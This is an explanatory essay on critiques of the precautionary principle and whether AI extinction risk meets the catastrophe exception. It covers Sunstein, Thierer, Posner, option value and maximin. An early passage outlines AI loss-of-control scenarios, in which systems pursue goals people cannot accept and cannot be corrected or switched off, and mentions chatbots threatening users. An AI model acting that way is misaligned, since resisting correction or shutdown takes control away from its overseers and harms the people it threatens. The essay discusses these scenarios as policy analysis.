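# The catastrophe exception in critiques of the precautionary principle, and whether advanced AI meets its conditions

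## What the precautionary principle asks and why its critics reject it

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about what to do when an activity might cause harm but nobody has proven that it will. The weaker rules permit governments to act before there is proof, and the stronger ones require them to. Over several decades, regulators and campaigners have invoked the principle over drinking water, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and the climate, but they have rarely meant quite the same thing by it. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and probably the principle's best-known critic, counted at least twenty incompatible definitions.

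Many economists and free-market writers agree with him. They argue that the principle blocks useful technology, doesn't account for the dangers of doing nothing and, read strictly, provides no guidance. Yet many of them concede that some special caution makes sense when a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. This concession is the catastrophe exception.

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a prime example of a technology that deserves precaution, because its future is uncertain and its worst outcome is dreadful. Tokson was responding to the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who argue that nobody can estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity well enough to justify limiting anyone's freedom. Both sides agree that the risk is very hard to quantify, but they disagree about whether that uncertainty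 supports precaution.

"AI extinction" covers several different scenarios. In a loss-of-control scenario, developers build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, fail to give them goals that people can live with, and then cannot correct them or switch them off. Tokson looks for a precedent for each step, citing machines that already beat people at chess and Go, chatbots that insult and threaten their users, and species that died out after a more capable one moved in. In a misuse scenario, someone who wants mass death gets competent help from an AI system that follows instructions, for instance in designing a pathogen. Gradual displacement could happen without anyone intending harm. Companies, armies and governments replace people with AI one role at a time, because the AI is cheaper or better, until nobody in power depends on human work or consent and people lose their hold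 on the resources that keep them alive. These scenarios reached mainstream policy debate in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify how extinction would happen, which matters for anyone choosing a precaution, since a measure that stops someone from designing a pathogen may do nothing about displacement.

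### The weak form and the strong form

The usual example of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out only one argument for delay, so a government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or because the damage would be minor.

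Some critics think this is so weak as to be empty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Sunstein objects that everyone already complies with it. But regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos for want of proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the weak form restricts which decision methods a government may use. If a method requires numerical probabilities and nobody has any, relying on it means doing nothing because of uncertainty, which the Rio Declaration rules out.

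The standard example of the strong form is the statement from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the 32 attendees, who included scientists, treaty negotiators and activists, and the organisers published the statement in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under it, people "should" take precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The statement also shifts the burden of proof, so that the proponent of an activity must carry it "rather than the public".

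A weedkiller with conflicting safety studies illustrates the shift. Under Rio, an official who wants to restrict it still has to make a case, but nobody can dismiss that case merely because the studies conflict. Under Wingspread, the manufacturer has to make the case that it is safe, and loses as long as the studies conflict. The two forms often lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but they differ when it is thin, as it nearly always is for a new technology.

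### Why the strong form forbids everything

Sunstein leaves the weak form alone. His target in Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is a rule that demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and even at high cost. He does grant his opponents a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so that one crank with a theory cannot set the whole thing off. (He is a little less generous elsewhere. When he quotes the Wingspread statement he drops the word "fully" from "not fully established scientifically", which makes the demand sound tougher than it was.)

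The trouble with such a rule, he argues, is that regulation creates possible risks too. His best example is arsenic in American drinking water. The old limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. On the worst-case estimate, the old limit might kill more than 100 people a year, so keeping it violates the strong principle. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The cost could also lead to deaths by making people poorer, since richer people tend to live longer. Estimates range from one death per $7 million of regulatory spending to one per $50 million, with one careful study putting it at $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year, or about 13 using the careful study's figure. Some at the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that households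 would switch from the more expensive public supply to private wells with high levels of contamination. The new limit therefore violates the strong principle as well.

Sunstein does not vouch for any of these numbers, and he doesn't need to, because speculative evidence of harm is enough to trigger the strong form of the principle, and the evidence linking regulatory spending to deaths is at least that strong. The principle also counts against requiring long drug tests, because patients die waiting, and against banning nuclear power, because the country burns more coal. As Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the principle ends up forbidding "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

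He thinks people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks, so a rule that forbids everything can seem to give clear advice. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, believe nature is more benign than it is, and worry most about whichever danger comes easily to mind.

Precautions can kill people, and researchers have tried to measure how many. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear stations stopped running and utilities burned fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose, households used less energy, and more people died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation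 plus a projected 130 from radiation, and calculated that deaths from higher electricity prices would exceed that total within four years. That calculation extrapolates from their sample to the whole country. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports the cold-weather deaths but omits the comparison with the accident, so the finding that cold-weather deaths rose is probably safer to rely on. The evacuation was also a precaution, and it accounts for about nine-tenths of the accident's toll.

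The objection works only against a version of the principle that vetoes every option that might cause a death. An official who may compare lives saved with lives lost can still decide on the arsenic limit. If the new limit saves six people and kills four, it is worth having on that count; if it saves six and kills 29, it isn't; if it saves 100, it is worth having on any of the estimates. The article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Sunstein's target a straw man. It draws on the economist Alan Randall, who found that the argument assumes, without saying so, that any risk at all can trigger the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting roughly balance. The article replies that most formulations are about severe dangers, and that the two sides were typically unequal in case studies that Poul Harremoës and others published in 2001.

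This reply seems right about Rio but only half right about Wingspread, which has no severity threshold. Wingspread does call for examining all the alternatives, "including no action", which at least invites comparison. But once defenders of precaution agree to compare dangers by size, "better safe than sorry" no longer settles anything, and the argument has to be about how large each danger is. Sunstein would be content with that. Comparing dangers by size also clearly leaves room for precaution when one danger is far larger than everything weighed against it.

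### No errors, no learning

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had a different objection, which would hold even if every risk lay on one side. He thought the principle rests on a mistaken view of where safety comes from. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* written days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote. He argued that first models are rarely reliable, and that the second generation is safer because people have used the first and fixed its faults. He thought the steam engine would never have passed the test that opponents of nuclear power were demanding.

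His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the letter's argument into a theory, which *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990) reviews at length. Wildavsky contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, usually through a central authority that vets each trial in advance. Resilience means letting many people make small trials, watching what goes wrong and recovering from it. He prefers resilience for three reasons. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new thing. The same thing can bring both dangers and benefits, so banning it to prevent the dangers also prevents the benefits. And a system whose parts never face any risk loses the ability to cope with surprises. He therefore judges a new technology by whether its net benefit is positive, rather than by whether it might do harm.

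Wealth is important to this argument because it provides spare resources for dealing with whatever problems arise. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, an admiring review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, repeats the liability lawyer Peter Huber's claim that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

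Wildavsky thought anticipation makes sense when people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he favored more resilience and less prevention, since preventive measures taken without it may do more harm than good. Both kinds are usually missing for new technologies.

Short, a sociologist, thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Wildavsky infers that new technology must do more good than harm because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive. Short objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through the anticipatory public health monitoring that Wildavsky distrusts. Wildavsky also adds up benefits and harms across everyone, which is little comfort to people who suffer from somebody else's error. Short's most relevant objection here is that Wildavsky relies on some parts of a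 system surviving as backups when others fail, which works only if the failures are independent. In large systems with tightly connected parts, one failure can cause the next.

Trial and error works only when errors are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, so society could not learn from an error that killed everyone. Wildavsky largely recognised this. Even in the 1979 letter, he would guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and leave the rest to resilience, and his publisher says he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His general argument persists in the AI debate. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that some harm is inevitable as society learns about generative AI, and favours rules for particular uses over general ones.

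### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Both objections raise the question of how a sensible person decides without good probabilities. An invented example introduces the terms decision theorists use for this. A county must approve or refuse a new pesticide. The figures are gains and losses in millions of dollars.

| | The pesticide is safe | The pesticide poisons the groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +100 | −1,000 |
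| Refuse | +10 | +10 |

Suppose first that the county has long experience with chemicals of this type and knows that one in a hundred poisons the groundwater. This is a situation of risk, meaning that the county knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. It can then calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Approving is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 89, and refusing is worth 10, so the county should approve. If the chance of poisoning were one in ten, approving would be worth 90 − 100, or −10, and the county should refuse. Refusing becomes the better option when the chance of poisoning rises above about 8.2 percent.

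Now suppose the pesticide is the first of its kind. The county can still fill in the table, but it has no basis for assigning probabilities. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Many economists deny that it exists, arguing that people make choices as if they had probabilities in mind. Sunstein, in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, insists that it is real and suggests that AI may be a case of it. Without probabilities, the county can't calculate expected values, but it can still use a rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of approving is −1,000 and the worst outcome of refusing is +10, so the county refuses.

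Under ignorance, the county cannot even list all the possible outcomes. The pesticide may have an effect that nobody has thought of, in which case the table is missing a column. Expected value fails again, and maximin has trouble too, since it can compare only the worst cases that somebody has listed.

Even where maximin applies, it can require giving up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. If the −1,000 were +9, approving could leave the county at most $1 million worse off than refusing and could leave it $90 million better off, but maximin would still require it to refuse. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulatory policy in general because it tends to make people worse off, though he finds it attractive under certain conditions.

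Tokson recommends maximin for AI, arguing that the danger is catastrophic and that nobody can calculate its likelihood precisely. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, likewise lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood is often difficult or impossible to quantify because nothing like them has happened before. But missing probabilities alone do not justify Tokson's recommendation, since the county also lacks them in the altered table, and maximin leads to a bad choice there. The recommendation also requires a worst case that is far worse than any cost of regulation and credible enough to include in the table.

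## How critics of precaution have worded the exception for catastrophes

Sunstein made an exception for catastrophes in the same 2002 article that called the precautionary principle paralyzing. He granted that it makes sense to spend money against "a small chance of complete disaster", gave spending against terrorism as an example, and compared it to buying insurance. But he didn't think the insurance argument could justify the principle as a whole, because a government that tries to insure against everything faces risks on every side. He needed a rule that covered catastrophes and excluded other risks, and he reworded one several times over the next two decades.

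Other critics wrote their own versions of the exception, and the differences are large enough to change whether AI qualifies. A one-in-a-hundred chance that AI ends humanity in 30 years easily meets the conditions in some versions and fails those in others.

### Sunstein's principle and its three strengths

Sunstein stated his view most fully in two overlapping articles. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) has one principle for irreversible harms, which treats a precaution as buying an option to act later, and another for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) covers only catastrophes and applies the idea to climate change, avian flu, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism. By a catastrophe, Sunstein means something that kills at least hundreds of thousands of people. He argues that when such an outcome is possible, it makes sense to take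 precautions against the worst case. How much precaution depends on which of three strengths of the principle one adopts.

Under the weakest version of the exception, officials need only weigh the expected harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose an activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people. The expected toll is 200 deaths. American regulators put a dollar value on preventing one expected death, known as the value of a statistical life, and Sunstein uses $6 million. Removing the risk is then worth 200 × $6 million, or $1.2 billion, and a government that can remove it for less should do so.

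No cost-benefit analyst would object to this exception. Sunstein thinks it needs stating because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. A one-in-a-million chance sounds like no chance at all, and a government that treats it that way will spend nothing to prevent the loss.

A stronger version adds a premium to the expected value. It treats 200 million deaths in one event as worse than 200 deaths repeated a million times, on the grounds that a country may not survive losing 200 million people at once. Homeowners reason this way when they buy insurance. Someone with a $500,000 house and a one-in-1,000 chance of fire each year has an expected loss of $500 a year, but may happily pay $800 for a policy because losing the house would be ruinous. A government with the same attitude might spend $2 billion on Sunstein's risk instead of $1.2 billion. The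 arithmetic doesn't determine how big the premium should be, so officials have a good deal of discretion.

Both versions need a probability. If the chance could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand, the same calculation gives anything from $1.2 billion to $1.2 trillion, a range too wide to be much help in setting a budget. When nobody can supply a probability, the strongest version uses maximin, the worst-case rule under which the county refused its pesticide.

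In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein called his rule the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. He argued that if aggressive measures against global warming are justified, one reason is that the harm may be catastrophic and existing science can't assign probabilities to the worst cases. The principle matters most when both conditions hold. When good probabilities are available, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is mostly adequate without it.

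He also put four qualifications on it in that book. Officials should not avert a catastrophe by steps that "would create catastrophic risks of their own". They should pick the least costly measure that works. They should consider who bears the burden, especially when it falls on those least able to carry it. And "costs matter as such", so even the cheapest adequate precaution may be too expensive.

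The qualification about cost fits poorly with maximin. Under strict maximin, the cost of a precaution matters only if it is itself the worst thing that could happen. Once costs count in their own right, officials have to judge how much safety the money is buying. For that they need at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is, which they were supposed to lack. Sunstein doesn't have a formula for this judgment. His qualifications turn maximin into a looser rule, roughly that a precaution should be taken if the worst case is dreadful and the cost is bearable. That is probably sensible, though much depends on what counts as bearable.

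### What Sunstein changed later

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein contrasted his principle with a cruder one. Dick Cheney, the American vice president, had become famous for the view that officials should treat a 1 percent chance of an unacceptable catastrophe as a certainty. Sunstein replied that governments would be paralyzed if they forbade every action with a 1 percent chance of causing significant harm, but that "narrower and better precautionary principles can be devised" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog). He also noted that Cheney applied the doctrine to terrorism but not to climate change.

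By Sunstein's own numbers, a 1 percent chance of 200 million deaths is 2 million expected deaths, and removing that risk is worth $12 trillion at $6 million per death. Under Cheney's rule, all 200 million deaths would count, so removing the same risk would be worth $1,200 trillion, more than the world produces in a decade. A believer in Sunstein's weakest version would still spend heavily on a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but only up to a limit.

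The larger change was in Sunstein's attitude to maximin. In *Laws of Fear* he described it as an appealing rule whenever uncertainty is present, though particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. By 2020 he had turned against it as a general rule, and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) is mostly about the exceptions. He argued there that governments may need maximin when they lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to accept.

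*Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* lists three ways in which eliminating the worst case can go wrong: it may impose high risks and costs, create new risks that are themselves uncertain, or eliminate large benefits, which the paper calls potential "miracles".

Maximin could rule out a technology with enormous benefits, which is a serious concern for any new technology. If the county's pesticide had some unknown chance of ending famine, maximin would still tell the county to refuse it, while most people would want to consider it longer. If the worst case were human extinction, though, nobody would survive to benefit, and getting a cure for cancer ten years late is a smaller loss than never getting one. But ten years of cancer deaths are still a large loss by any of Sunstein's measures, and he gives them more space in his later writing than in his earlier writing.

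### Thierer's test

Adam Thierer, a free-market technology analyst then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, starts from the opposite default, which he calls "permissionless innovation". People may try out new technologies without asking permission, and anyone who wants to stop them in advance has to make the case. In the first edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer warned that if policy is made in constant fear of worst cases, the best cases will never come about. Readers kept asking him when precaution does make sense, so he added a section to answer them.

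In the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) writes that precaution may be needed against "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". In those cases, governments could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". A table beside this passage adds that the harm should be highly probable. According to the table, precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are highly improbable, intangible, distant or unclear in their timeline, reversible, or trivial.

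Thierer borrowed the idea from Sunstein and calls it an "anti-catastrophe principle". His notes cite both *Laws of Fear* and the article on catastrophic harm, including the qualifications about cost. But he added two conditions, high probability and immediacy, that greatly narrow Sunstein's exception. Removing a 1 percent chance of 200 million deaths is worth $12 trillion by Sunstein's calculation, but in Thierer's table that risk would fall under highly improbable harms, for which he thinks precaution generally makes no sense.

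It isn't clear that he meant this. The table separates harms that have all five features from harms that have none. It doesn't cover a harm that is catastrophic and irreversible but unlikely or far off, which is how most people would describe an extinction scenario. His examples of justified precaution are restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas. Most people who wanted uranium would do nothing terrible with it, so governments restrict it because of how bad the rare case would be. If precaution always required a high probability of harm, there would be no reason to restrict uranium.

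It is also unclear whether a harm has to meet every condition. The test reads like a list of joint requirements, and Thierer and Wilt's checklist for policymakers, *Permissionless Innovation*, joins them with "and": the harm should be "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible". But a few pages after the table in the book, Thierer writes that policymakers should be concerned about outcomes that are "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic". An AI catastrophe in 2050 would fail the first version because it isn't immediate, but would pass the second because it is both catastrophic and irreversible. "And" is probably the fairer reading, since it fits the table, the checklist and the book's general argument, which is that restrictions should rest on "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". Taken literally, that requirement would eliminate the exception, because nobody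 can have evidence of an actual human extinction.

He softened his wording in a 2017 talk, published by the Technology Liberation Front as *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, where he asked for evidence of "concrete potential harm" rather than mere fear of hypothetical worst cases. Such evidence can exist before the harm occurs. A chemist, for example, can show without mixing two substances that they would explode together. In the same talk he conceded that neither his side nor the precautionary side has produced a shared definition of technological harm, which makes it hard to say what would count as concrete.

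Thierer also accepts a reason for precaution that falls outside the table. He thinks the case for prudence is easier to make when a technology raises questions about "what it means to be human". His examples are genetic experimentation and human cloning, neither of which would kill hundreds of thousands of people in the next year. Thierer and Wilt class these cases with catastrophic harm as "truly hard problems" that may justify targeted and limited laws. A government could presumably use this reasoning to justify precaution toward some kinds of AI, but the debate would then be about human nature and would do little to address fears of extinction.

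### Whether a distant catastrophe counts

Sunstein and Thierer disagree most sharply about timing. Thierer sees a weaker case for precaution when the harm is distant or its date is unclear, whereas Sunstein thinks such a harm calls for more vigilance. He reasons that politicians have a motive to delay without justification when the costs of a precaution fall on today's voters and the benefits arrive long after the next election. He made this argument one of the foundations of the catastrophe principle.

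Thierer and Sunstein describe real biases that point in opposite directions. Thierer thinks people panic about new technology because they give bad news more weight than good and romanticize the past, and because newspapers and interest groups profit from alarm. He expects fears about the distant future to look silly when that future arrives, since people usually adapt. Sunstein agrees that people overreact to dangers that come vividly to mind, but he thinks they also neglect dangers that don't, and a catastrophe without precedent has no victims to remember. Human extinction caused by AI is an odd case for both of them because it has no precedent but is familiar from the *Terminator* films. Thierer complains that almost every book by the technology critics he discusses alludes to those films.

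The better argument for immediacy is that a distant danger leaves time to learn more and to invent a remedy, so money spent on it today may be wasted. This is Wildavsky's case for resilience again, and it is a good one for harms that grow slowly and visibly.

A test of immediacy ought to be based on how long a precaution will remain available, rather than on how soon the harm will arrive. Imagine an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 30 years, and that engineers can deflect only if they launch something in the next five. By Thierer's table, the distance of the harm counts against precaution, but a government that waits for the harm to become immediate will have lost its only chance to prevent it. Thierer's condition causes no problem for dangers that people can still stop at the last minute. When the chance to act will end before the harm is immediate, his condition rules out precaution,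 and these are the cases where waiting is most dangerous. A friendlier version of his test would require the decision, rather than the harm, to be immediate, and it's hard to see what a defender of permissionless innovation would lose by accepting that.

Thierer's test also requires a harm to be highly probable. In support of the test, he cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who gives the precautionary principle a "legitimate but limited role". But Majone would allow it where there is an imminent danger of irreversible damage "and/or" where scientists know too little about causes to reach a consensus. Poor knowledge can therefore be enough to justify precaution under Majone's version, whereas it would prevent a harm from meeting Thierer's test, since nobody can call a harm highly probable when they don't understand what would cause it.

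### Posner's narrower catastrophe

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) about a much narrower class of events than Sunstein's. In *The Big One*, a review essay for economists, Parson (2007) describes the book's subject as risks whose worst cases "could end advanced human civilization or worse". Posner examined four such risks: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. The Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people, was a catastrophe by Sunstein's definition but fell well short of Posner's.

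The description of the book at Labyrinth Books, a bookshop, includes "conquest by superintelligent robots" among possible extinction events that deserve serious thought. So a leading member of the law-and-economics school, which is not known for precautionary thinking, put AI in this category almost two decades before the 2023 statement on extinction, although it wasn't one of the four risks he chose to analyse in depth.

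Posner required the harm to be extremely severe but accepted a low probability. He wanted governments to assess these risks with cost-benefit analysis even when their probability is tiny, and he thought they were doing too little. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the notice for a lecture he gave on the book, said the lecture would explain how conventional cost-benefit analysis "must be modified" before it can be applied to such risks. The book's table of contents, as listed by the bookseller Powell's, includes a section called "A modest version of the precautionary principle", next to others on discounting to present value and on risk versus uncertainty. According to another review, Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate*, he took a benign view of precautionary principles and considered how they would sharpen or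 distort people's thinking.

Posner's best-known number is the $600 trillion cost he put on human extinction. Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, called it perhaps the greatest unintentional reductio ad absurdum in the history of Chicago law and economics. The figure is oddly low. About 6.4 billion people were alive in 2004, so it values each life at a little under $100,000, while Sunstein uses $6 million. At Posner's figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million. Sunstein calculated that removing the same chance of 200 million deaths is worth $1.2 billion, twice as much. Posner's number may have other faults, but he didn't make his case for precaution by inflating the value of human life.

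### Goklany's ranking

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2001), published by the Cato Institute, the policy analyst Indur Goklany proposed criteria for ranking risks rather than an exception for catastrophes. He accepted that most policies reduce some risks and increase others. Each of his criteria applies when other things are equal. Threats to human life outrank threats to health, and both generally outrank threats to the environment. Immediate threats outrank distant ones, and more certain threats outrank less certain ones. Between equally certain threats, the one with more expected deaths comes first. Irreversible harms get more weight, and harms that people have the technology to cope with get less.

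Goklany's criteria are reasonable for comparing threats that differ on only one of them, but they are hard to apply when they conflict. An extinction scenario ranks first on deaths and irreversibility but near the bottom on certainty and immediacy, and Goklany gives no weights for trading one criterion against another. Comparing expected deaths would settle many such conflicts, but he applies the deaths criterion only to threats that are equally certain. Someone who worries about AI and someone who doesn't could therefore both follow his ranking and still disagree.

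He is less strict than Thierer about time, though. He gives threats further in the future lower priority but doesn't exclude them, so a distant threat can still outrank a nearer one if it is bad enough in other ways.

### Whether the exception is ad hoc

A skeptic may suspect that these critics rejected the precautionary principle and then kept the part they liked. A contributor to the Volokh Conspiracy agreed with Sunstein that the general principle is incoherent, but complained that the replacements in *Worst-Case Scenarios* seem somewhat "ad hoc".

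One objection is that the critics have no principled reason for treating catastrophes differently. This objection fails against the weakest version of Sunstein's principle, because that version doesn't treat them differently. It multiplies the size of the harm by its probability, as cost-benefit analysis does with arsenic in drinking water, and the result is large because the harm is large. Anyone who rejects the strong precautionary principle for ignoring the size of risks has already accepted the reasoning behind this version of the exception.

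The complaint is stronger against the other two. Defending the premium requires a reason to count a death in a catastrophe for more than a death in a car crash. The natural reason is that a society may never recover from losing most of its people, but this applies to very few disasters. It doesn't obviously apply at the low end of Sunstein's definition, since large countries have lost hundreds of thousands of people and recovered. Defending maximin requires an argument for setting probabilities aside when the stakes are highest. Sunstein has offered arguments for both, but he has also revised them, and a reader could fairly find them convenient.

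The other part of the complaint is that the exception brings back the paralysis. One can imagine a catastrophe on either side of most large decisions. Genetically modified crops might wreck an ecosystem, and banning them might cause a famine. If any conceivable catastrophe can trigger the exception, it forbids both the crops and the ban, and Sunstein's original objection applies to his own rule. Mises Daily's reviewer raised a more political version of this worry. Posner's list of small chances led him to support more public money for NASA, federal review of risky experiments, an international environmental agency and less liberty in the name of security, and the reviewer thought these conclusions were enough to condemn the method.

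Sunstein defends the principle by pointing to its qualifications. If a precaution would create a catastrophic risk of its own, the principle no longer supports it, and officials have to compare the two dangers as they would any others. This avoids the contradiction of forbidding both options. The principle also doesn't apply to the great majority of activities, from weedkillers to ride-sharing apps, because their worst cases fall far short of hundreds of thousands of deaths.

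This defense makes the exception easy to defeat, because an opponent of any precaution can name a catastrophe that the precaution might cause. Someone will say that if we slow down AI, a hostile country will build it first, or a cure for the next pandemic will come too late. If one speculative catastrophe is enough to trigger the exception, another should be enough to cancel it, and the exception would rarely apply. The only way to avoid this is to require some minimum credibility from the scenarios on both sides. Sunstein does ask for a minimum threshold of plausibility, and much of the argument about AI is over where to set it.

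The table sets out what each writer asks for. The entries for Thierer assume that a harm has to meet all his conditions.

| Condition | Sunstein | Thierer | Posner | Goklany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | At least hundreds of thousands of deaths | Catastrophic and tangible | End of advanced civilization, or worse | No minimum; deaths rank above other harms |
| Irreversibility | Not needed; covered by a separate principle | Required | Not a separate condition | Raises a threat's priority |
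| Probability or plausibility | Low is enough; none needed under uncertainty, above a minimum of plausibility | Highly probable | Low is enough | More certain threats rank higher |
| Immediacy | Not needed; distance invites unjustified delay | Required | Not needed; later harms are discounted | Sooner threats rank higher |
| No equal catastrophe on the other side | Required | Required, following Sunstein | Weighed along with other costs | Risks on both sides enter the ranking |
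| Affordable cost | Required, using the least costly means | Must pass benefit-cost analysis | Must pass modified cost-benefit analysis | Counts through the risks that lost wealth creates |

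## Whether AI extinction scenarios are irreversible in the required sense

Extinction meets every test of severity that the critics have proposed. It would kill about eight billion people, while Sunstein's threshold is hundreds of thousands. It is also irreversible in the plainest sense, since nobody would remain to reverse it. A critic who thinks AI fails this part of the exception therefore has to argue about the path to extinction. The usual argument, which goes back to Wildavsky, is that people will notice errors and fix them while they are small. If so, the final outcome matters much less, because the errors would be fixed before they led to extinction.

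### What Sunstein means by irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in a way, because time runs in one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special principle. Irreversibility needs a narrower meaning before it can justify one, and Sunstein offers two.

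One conception of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics. It treats some losses as irreversible because the thing lost is unique and money can't really replace it, as when a species of tiger or elephant dies out. Human extinction surely qualifies. But Sunstein says this conception doesn't favor any particular policy, so it is little help in deciding how much to give up for safety.

The other sense of irreversibility comes from economics and is more relevant to policy. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a wild area or develop it when nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. For example, authorities that preserve a virgin redwood forest can still log it later, but they can't undo the logging. Fisher later listed three conditions under which the reversible choice has extra value,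 called option value: people are uncertain about the costs and benefits, they can expect to learn more over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is based on the idea that regulators who face an irreversible loss, and don't know how large or likely it is or when it would come, should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. He calls this attitude "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn", and by acting he means taking the precaution. With a new technology, the precaution is often to hold off building it, so "act, then learn" can mean delaying the technology while researchers study it.

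### A forest with a price on waiting

Suppose a town owns a forest. Clearing it would earn $4 million in the first decade and $20 million in the second. Left standing, the forest would earn nothing in the first decade. In the second, it would be worth $40 million if botanists have found something useful in it and nothing if they haven't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the botanists will report at the end of the first decade.

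| Value in millions of dollars | The botanists find something | They find nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Protect it forever | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait a decade, then decide | 40 | 20 | 30 |

If the town had to decide once and for all, it would clear the forest, since clearing is worth $24 million and keeping it is worth $20 million. Waiting for the botanists' report is worth $30 million, even though the town gives up the first decade's $4 million. Without the report, the town could expect only $20 million from waiting, whichever choice it then made. The report therefore adds $10 million, which is $6 million more than waiting costs. The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision the "quasi-option value", which here is $10 million.

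Now suppose that the forest and the botanists are the same as before, but the only buyer for the land will leave for good if the town turns down the offer. Waiting is now irreversible too. If the town waits, it will have to keep the forest, which is worth $20 million on average, so it should clear the forest now for $24 million. But if the town could pay the buyer to keep the offer open, that would be worth up to $6 million.

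Sunstein warns that irreversible losses may lie on both sides, as they do in this second version. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions means spending a lot of money that cannot be recovered, which economists count as an irreversible loss. It may also mean relying more on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers. He writes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Fisher similarly thought it unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty about climate change was a reason to invest in control sooner or later. Posner was more confident. He described early emission cuts as buying an option to stop warming more cheaply later, and he thought the same reasoning applied to other catastrophic risks. Sunstein agrees that the cuts buy this option but says a full analysis must also count the irreversible losses they cause.

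A pause in AI development would also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure or a lead permanently lost to a rival country. But people could lift a mistaken pause and still get most of the benefits of AI, as in the forest example when the buyer stays. If the pause hardened into a permanent ban, or let a hostile government take permanent control, it would resemble the case where the buyer leaves. Option value therefore supports reversible precautions much more strongly than irreversible ones. *Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to AI governance. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, and argues for keeping options open across a broad range of scenarios.

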